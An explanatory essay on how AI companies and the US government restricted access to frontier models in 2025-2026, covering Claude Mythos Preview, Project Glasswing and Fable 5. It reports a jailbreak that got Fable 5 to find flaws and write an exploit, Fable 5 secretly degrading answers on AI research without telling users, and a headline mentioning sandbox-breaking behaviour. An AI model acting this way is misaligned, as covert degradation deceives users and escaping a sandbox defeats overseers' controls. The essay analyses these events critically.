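In January 2025 OpenAI's Chinese competitor DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and whose reasoning anyone could read. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but added that not all his colleagues agreed. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product, said the company would show more of its models' reasoning, but that showing all of it would lead to "competitive distillation". In February OpenAI introduced longer summaries of some models' reasoning, but still did not show the raw text.

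In May 2025, OpenAI published a letter stating, "We want to open source very capable models." In August it released two, called gpt-oss, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. Rather than stage the release, as it had with GPT-2, OpenAI first trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It reported that even this version did not reach the level its safety policy classed as high. Whether releasing open-weight models is wise remains disputed.

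The gpt-oss models also produce reasoning that anyone who runs them can read in full. OpenAI said it had not trained this reasoning to be presentable, and it handled the risk of offensive or misleading text by advising developers to filter the reasoning before showing it to users. The comparison with OpenAI's commercial models is imperfect, because the gpt-oss models were less capable than its best and a developer can't hide what a program writes on someone else's computer. Still, it suggests that unpleasant text alone was not a strong enough reason to hide the commercial models' reasoning, and that fear of distillation was a large part of the reason.

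### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left in 2018, and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by turning OpenAI towards profit. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said in his opening statement that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk's lawyer told the jury in his closing argument that OpenAI had failed to open-source its technology as its founding charter required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

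The verdict in Musk's case against OpenAI does not settle whether the company broke a commitment to openness, let alone whether its secrecy made anyone safer. On 18 May the jury found, after about 90 minutes, that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). She had told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Musk's lawyer was preparing an appeal, and an antitrust part of the case was still open (SFist, 2026, *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI*).

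Musk was a poor advocate for openness. He had answered "Yup" in 2016, and OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy pointed out that he had not set up xAI as an open-source non-profit either. But his complaint could be true even though he had an interest in harming a competitor, and the case produced evidence that the public would not otherwise have seen.

Some of this evidence concerned OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. The original, from 2015, said that OpenAI would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable", which gave it wide discretion. OpenAI later removed the open-source aim. According to the reporter's summary of Eddy's closing argument in KTVU's *Live updates*, it did so to avoid speeding up competitors' progress. The summary is not a transcript, and Eddy may have meant either that faster competitors would be less careful about safety, which was Sutskever's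 worry in 2016, or that they would take OpenAI's customers.

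## Claude Mythos Preview and access for chosen partners

In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, but it found little evidence of either. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Outsiders could test this danger more easily than the one OpenAI had feared. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave it to selected companies and foundations so that they could repair their software before criminals had a similar tool.

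### The partners and their terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which shares its name with the access programme, lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

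On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) justifies the choice by the scale of possible harm: for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access too, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether the full list fit the stated reason.

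Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model could also write exploits, working code that uses a flaw to break in. Anthropic's previous best model had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

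### Why a head start can protect users

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that a million companies run. If she publishes it at once, criminals can attack all of them before a fix exists, but if she tells nobody, the flaw stays open for whoever finds it next. The usual compromise is to tell the program's maintainers privately and publish after 90 days. If they release a fix sooner, she publishes about 45 days after its release, so that users have time to install it.

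A public model that finds flaws cheaply would undermine this arrangement, because anyone could discover the flaws during the waiting period. Anthropic therefore delayed the model's public release as well. Restricting access was easier for Anthropic than for the bird flu board, because Anthropic's partners, like GPT-3's customers, could use the model without getting a copy that they might pass on.

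The delay protects users only from flaws that defenders find and fix, and only if users install the fixes before attackers have an equally good tool. A fix that nobody installs can leave users less safe, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

### What outsiders could check

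Some of the evidence was public from the first day. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) found the OpenBSD repair, dated 25 March, and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. For flaws that were still open, Anthropic published hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and nobody can feasibly recover the document from it. When Anthropic later publishes the document, readers can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. This makes it hard to invent discoveries afterwards, but it doesn't prove that an unpublished flaw is real or serious.

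The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own test of the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker must complete 32 steps to fully control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

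The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model lost nothing by setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, and said it could not tell how the model would do against strong defences. The advantage was also mostly in long attacks. On isolated exercises, Mythos Preview scored much like GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*

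In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the same network in 6 of 10 runs. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it also finished a second network, which the April version had failed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in 3 of 10 runs, as many as Mythos Preview in April. Ten runs are too few to rank the models with confidence. If two equally good models had ten runs each and nine successes in total, their scores would differ by three or more over a third of the time. The results are good evidence that the danger was real, but they do little to show that only Anthropic had a model this dangerous.

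Soon after the launch, the security company AISLE tried to show that much smaller models were good enough. It gave cheap open-weight models the sections of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and they recognised much of what was wrong. This was much easier than what Anthropic had done, because AISLE had already picked the right few lines out of a very large program. A model that flags almost any code as flawed would also pass such a test, so a fair test must also include code without the flaw. AISLE sells its own flaw-finding system, which gave it a reason to play down the importance of any particular model. Its experiment suggests that a patient attacker with a good method for choosing code could make some progress with public tools, but not that such tools could replace Mythos.

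Anthropic made a similar concession on 22 May, when it published its first results, again under the title *Project Glasswing* (2026). It wrote that many models on general sale could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The strongest testimony Willison cites also suggests this. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said that AI-written reports of flaws had changed within about a month from junk to real findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, said he was spending hours a day on them. Both men said this before Anthropic announced Mythos, when hardly anyone outside the company had it, so most of those reports probably came from other models.

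### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Most of these were in the partners' own software, and the public could see few details. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms that Anthropic had engaged, had examined 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. They confirmed 91 percent as real but only 62 percent as high or critical.

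Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of what happened to the open-source reports, and Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, preserves an early version.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share doubled. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, at least 967 of those reports still had no known patch more than five months later, well past the usual 90 days.

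These figures make the programme look somewhat worse than it was. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms. Other reports concern flaws that a maintainer may reasonably decide not to fix. The count covers all Claude models and excludes flaws that partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

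Mozilla has paid engineers and controls its own code, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Some of their maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. Companies that used an ordinary public model, Opus 4.7, to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The main shortage was therefore of people to check and repair code. Access to a stronger model does little to relieve that shortage unless the model also writes patches that maintainers trust.

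### Marketing, scarce computers and favoured customers

Altman called the announcement "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing Anthropic to a company that has built a bomb and says, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in fewer hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

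Anthropic did benefit. The announcement advertised its model, and the credits cost it less than $100 million in cash because it was giving away its own product. Partners who built their security work around the model would later have to pay for it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) said selective access gave both companies "the best of both worlds", since they could keep hacking tools from criminals and still sell them while they considered going public. But Altman was a competitor, and OpenAI soon restricted its own models in much the same way.

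Bruce Schneier, a security expert with no competing model to sell, made a stronger complaint in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called the project a fantastic PR move and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also found it suspicious that so few flaws had been patched and that Anthropic asked readers to trust figures it would not explain in detail. Anthropic had already said in its update that details would endanger users until the patches were widely installed. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of unpatched flaws, but a weaker one for withholding each partner's totals of flaws found and fixed. Some partners, however, may not have wanted to publish those totals. The institute's trials only partly count against Schneier's view of the model's superiority, because they measured attacks on a network and he was writing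 about finding flaws in code.

Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was justified in this case and called the delay "a reasonable trade-off". He was not a partner, so he would have to wait for the model.

A draft of the announcement had leaked some days earlier through a badly configured website, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft contained much the same warning, but unlike Sutskever's 2016 email, it was written for the public, so the leak is little evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere.

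Some press reports said Anthropic limited access because it lacked the computing capacity to serve such a large model to everyone. The high price fits this explanation. A shortage may well have made the decision easier in April, but it does not by itself explain why Anthropic chose waterworks and open-source foundations as customers. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, except that it passed risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. A shortage explains this even less well, because a company that only wanted to save computing power would have no reason to sort questions by subject.

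The timing of that release also raises doubt about whether the whole delay was necessary. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that it had kept such models from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. On 2 June it said it had still not developed them, and a week later it released Fable 5. The filter was blunt, and Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that it would also divert some legitimate security work. Anthropic might have been able to offer a similarly blunt version sooner. In April it had said it wanted to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. That is a sensible precaution, but it also means that part of the delay reflected Anthropic's own pace of work.

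### Large partners, small firms and maintainers

Anthropic had a good reason for its choice of partners, since a fix to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it. But CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also sell security products, and their smaller competitors did not have access to the model. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Maintainers outside the programme might receive reports of flaws in their software, but they could not use Mythos to look for more or to check a patch.

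Anthropic widened access in stages. From 21 August, companies on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but could not give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access, because a customer who receives only a list of flaws and patches cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software.

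On 6 October it opened Mythos-class models to applicants in three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users |
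| Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |

An independent researcher needs a paid plan, government photo identification and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. This addresses much of the earlier complaint about maintainers. The higher tiers still favour established firms. A small testing company without a recognised credential must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply proof of recent work. It must also meet the same security requirements as a large company, including background checks and devices it controls. These conditions clearly serve safety, but they are harder for small firms to meet. Anthropic reviews applicants for the highest tier together with the US government.

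### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI had also been vetting security researchers. A week after the Mythos announcement, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted model for approved defenders. Soon afterwards it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a biology and drug research model for approved customers. It then gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.5.

In August OpenAI divided its security programme, Daybreak, into two tiers (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Blue is for defenders, and Red is for customers who test systems by attacking them. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September, after a pause that *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes to the company's safety protocols. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. On 5 November OpenAI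 gave selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security work. Although Altman preferred broad release, OpenAI ended up with nearly the same arrangement as Anthropic, with a filtered model for the public and a less restricted one for users it approves.

OpenAI put more emphasis on repairs. It said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. It also said it had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* cautions that independent verification is limited. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 a flaw, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If the figures are right, a well-funded criminal group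 could afford the same search once it had a comparable model. OpenAI is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits.

Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on the Blue tier put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is strongest for tasks that open models already do well, since refusing to help with those tasks slows defenders without hindering attackers.

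### How much time the restriction bought

| Date in 2026 | Who could use what | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations: Mythos Preview | |
| Late April | The public: GPT-5.5, with safeguards | Under 3 weeks |
| 9 June | The public: Fable 5, with risky security questions diverted | 9 weeks |
| 21 August | Enterprise customers: Mythos 5 scans of their own code | 19 weeks |
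| 6 October | Approved individuals: Mythos 5.1 for defensive work | 26 weeks |

GPT-5.5, a model on general sale, matched Mythos Preview's April result on the institute's first network within three weeks of the announcement. Some partners had started using Mythos Preview several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was perhaps two months. GPT-5.5's score measures its capability, but not how often OpenAI's safeguards would have blocked a criminal's requests. By early November, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had put a model of this class on general sale without such safeguards. From late April, users' protection therefore depended more on how well the safeguards worked than on how few people had access to the capability.

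The gap in ability between restricted and public models also narrowed. In November, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 flaws that others had already published. It rediscovered 89.6 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5, which is on general sale but was tested with its safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports these figures, which are Anthropic's own.

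Two months is enough for an organisation that can act quickly. When maintainers patched serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found, they took two weeks on average. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox. But OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more that were new to Mozilla, which rated them as high severity.

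## Claude Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research

Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026 with two kinds of safeguard. When it passed a question about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, the user saw a notice. If a user asked for help building frontier AI models, Fable 5 itself answered, but Anthropic made the answer worse without telling the user. Anthropic defended this hidden limit as a safety measure, but the limit also put some of its competitors at a disadvantage.

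### What users could see

Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user learns which model answered. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason and can choose to have another model answer instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes these arrangements.

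Because these safeguards are visible, their effect on performance is fairly easy to measure. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts triggered a refusal, and Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, compared with 88 percent for Mythos 5, the same model without these safeguards. A customer who often sees the notice can decide whether Fable 5 is still worth twice the price of Opus 4.8.

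Claude Fable 5 gave users no notice when it applied its limit on AI development. Willison quoted the first edition of the card, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. The safeguards applied to work on frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were the systems that prepare and run pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), the infrastructure that spreads training across many computers, and the design of machine learning chips.

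Anthropic named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, so the model may answer a different request from the one the user typed. A steering vector is a set of numbers that a developer adds to the model's internal calculations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of a model, or a small addition to it, which takes less computing power than retraining the whole model. The wording did not make clear which methods Anthropic used or how much worse the answers became. Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly.

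Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The burden on those few organisations could be large. If 1,000 organisations send 1,000 requests each, the limit affects 300 of the million requests. If all 300 come from one organisation, it gets weakened answers to 30 percent of its requests. If that organisation sends ten times as many requests as the others, the share is still about 3 percent. Outsiders could not check the estimate, because users had no way to tell when the limit applied.

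Press accounts disagree about whether Anthropic had documented the limit. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the documentation did not mention it and that Fable 5 quietly sent requests to a lesser model. The first edition of the card contradicts both claims. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, correctly reported that the limit appeared in a paragraph of the 319-page card. Anthropic revised that paragraph on 11 June, and the current card contains the replacement, with a note in the changelog about the earlier version.

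Anthropic had therefore disclosed the policy, though where few customers would look, and concealed each use of it. The disclosure deserves some credit, because the limit affected so few requests that outsiders might never have discovered it.

### The case for slowing other developers

Anthropic's argument starts from the fact that AI models are used to build the next ones. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, warns that rapid automated research could upset the balance of power within and between countries. If the AI systems doing the research had dangerous goals of their own, the result could be catastrophic. In the card, Anthropic added that it did not want to help other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". A technical limit could slow even developers who would ignore a contract.

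Anthropic admitted that it was uncertain how severe these risks were. In February it had rated the risk from automated research as very low for its models at the time. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined that rating with access to some unpublished material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its own researchers, and METR's tests were consistent with this. But a model can speed researchers up long before it can replace them. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, though it did not believe the pace had yet doubled.

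This is good evidence that acceleration is real, and it shows how much competitors stood to lose. In February, Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.6 for research and model training, and expected other frontier developers to sometimes do the same. Anthropic also used Mythos 5 extensively before the release. The hidden limit took some of this help away from outsiders, while Anthropic's own researchers kept it. The company had also confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release, which gave it another reason to protect its lead.

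The safety argument therefore holds only if Anthropic would use faster research more safely than the people it slowed down. This may be true of some competitors, but Anthropic made the comparison itself and benefited from the answer. The limit also depended on the kind of work, whereas one based purely on safety would depend on each developer's precautions. A careful competitor would have received the same weakened help as a reckless one, and so might a university team training a large model for research.

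### Weakened answers and failed ideas

Suppose a researcher has an idea for training models more efficiently and thinks there is a 50 percent chance it is good. She asks Fable 5 to write the code for a test. With the model's full help, a good idea would pass the test 80 percent of the time and a bad one 10 percent. If the test fails, the chance that her idea is good drops from 50 percent to about 18 percent, and she would be sensible to give it up.

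Now suppose the hidden limit weakens the code, so that even a good idea passes only 30 percent of the time. After a failure, her idea still has about a 44 percent chance of being good. She ought to try again with another tool, but she doesn't know the first one was faulty, so she draws the same conclusion as before and drops the idea. If she publishes the failure, other researchers may drop it too.

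A refusal would have delayed her by a few minutes, after which she could have used another model or written the code herself. Concealment takes away that choice, and she still pays full price. It also affects people the limit never applies to, since anyone who works on machine learning may suspect that a poor answer was deliberate. Independent testers who used Fable 5 to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, the danger Anthropic cited, would have risked measuring the weakened version.

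Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the limit, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so a visible safeguard takes time to make robust. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly and interfere with few innocent requests. Most users would therefore have been better off with the hidden version, as long as they trusted Anthropic to target it well. The few whose work it did affect were worse off, because they couldn't see the mistake and so couldn't complain about it.

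### The critics and the reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade a model's help without telling the user. According to Goldman, he also thought the policy made the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour much more credible. One bad safeguard doesn't show that the others were hype, and the UK's AI Security Institute had independently tested the cyber danger. But the policy damaged Anthropic's record, which outsiders have to rely on to judge warnings they can't test.

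Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to openly filter questions about cybersecurity and biology. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why it did not filter requests about AI research the same way. The inconsistency made him think this measure had far more to do with Anthropic's competitive position. He also argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is itself misaligned, meaning it doesn't do what people want. Lambert's own work fell within the restricted field, so he had a stake in the outcome but was also well placed to explain the harm.

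Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, thought Anthropic had restricted the wrong people. He argued that if the leading company wants to slow AI's improvement of itself, it should forbid its own staff to use its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He said this would stop the frontier from advancing and keep power from concentrating in one company. But it would work only until competitors caught up, since they could use the model to overtake the leader and then push the frontier further. It also doesn't address the worry about developers with weaker safeguards. Howard himself doesn't want a slowdown and would rather make such research as widely available as possible. Still, he identified the weakest point in Anthropic's position, which is that the company asked others to accept a restriction that did not apply to itself.

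Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared that the policy would hinder AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's examples did not include medical research, but a hidden classifier could have limited it by mistake without anyone noticing.

By 10 June Anthropic had backed down, telling reporters "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologising. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests did. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The quick change shows that Anthropic could have released the model with a visible limit, though this would have blocked more harmless work. Access to the whole model stopped on 12 June, after a US export-control directive mentioned in Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

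The restriction on frontier AI development remained, and Anthropic's own staff could still use its models for that work. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. *Behold Mythos!* objected that even a visible limit was unfair, and compared it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write applications that compete with its own. The comparison leaves out the safety argument, since nobody expects a competing Windows application to cause a catastrophe. It works better against Anthropic's contracts, which forbid customers to develop competing models whether or not those models are dangerous.

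### Contract terms, Windsurf and Cursor

Such contract terms are common in the industry. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and mkotlikov notes in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that the company's consumer terms cover competing products in general. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and says that Musk's xAI has similar terms. These terms raise rivals' costs without any appeal to safety, because a start-up that obeys them can't use the companies' best models to build a competitor, while each company can use its own.

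Milton preferred punishment after publication to licensing before it, and a contract works in a similar way. The company must discover a breach before it can close an account or sue, and the customer can read the rule beforehand and dispute the accusation. But a contract mainly restrains customers who keep their promises. Anthropic gave this as a reason for adding a technical limit, though a visible technical limit can also stop people who ignore the contract.

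Companies have also cut off competitors openly. In 2025, news reports said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a coding tool that offered Claude among other models. That June, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with only a few days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and also mentioned limited computing capacity. Windsurf's customers knew what they were losing and could switch to another model or connect their own Claude accounts. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

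A similar dispute began in 2026 over Cursor, another coding tool. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, bought Cursor to compete with the coding tools of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not give it future models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI attributed the decision to a lack of confidence that SpaceX would respect its terms, not to competition. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. It also said that its coming model, Astra, gave it a new level of accountability for how customers used its technology.

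Musk's sworn admission makes OpenAI's distrust easy to believe. But OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes directly with Cursor, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the withdrawal turned model access into a means of competing. OpenAI then let the November deadline pass, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in Cursor, by then called Grok Build, and added Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections on the use of the models and their output.

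OpenAI has published almost nothing about those protections. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain its change of heart, and repeats TechCrunch's guess that the company wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether better terms or more money persuaded OpenAI. The developers who used Cursor at least had 76 days' notice of the original deadline, which they could have spent testing other models or connecting their own OpenAI accounts.

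## US government control over model releases in 2026

Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to cut off Windsurf in 2025. A year later, US officials were helping to decide who could use the most capable American models. In June 2026, they issued an order under export law that led Anthropic to switch off two of those models worldwide. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any new power to license AI models.

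### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

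In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company that takes part can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, let the government examine it, and help the government choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The order allows the government up to 30 days of access before the model is released to "other trusted partners", not before public release, as summaries often say. The government therefore gets the model before banks and power companies, and the order sets no limit on how long the public waits after that.

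One clause bars reading this part of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes none. But the clause is narrow, and another section preserves all the powers agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

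The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The definition would come later, from a classified process. In 1695 the House of Commons objected to a similar omission in the Licensing Act, which banned "offensive" books without defining them. The report also notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out.

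### The letter of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026).

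Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The shutdown abruptly disrupted businesses that had built Fable 5 into their sales or programming tools. Although the measure was meant to hinder attackers, it also cut off the partners in Project Glasswing, who had been using Mythos 5 to defend their software.

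Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, publicly known flaws that other generally available models could find without a jailbreak. The company suspected that nobody could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a frontier model.

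Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted it to do so through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

### Amazon's report

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) confirmed that the jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. When a House committee asked about this in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm or deny it. He replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

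Amazon had mixed interests. It develops its own AI models, but it was also a Glasswing partner and sold access to Claude through its cloud service, so it too lost business from the suspension. Partners should report such findings whatever their motives.

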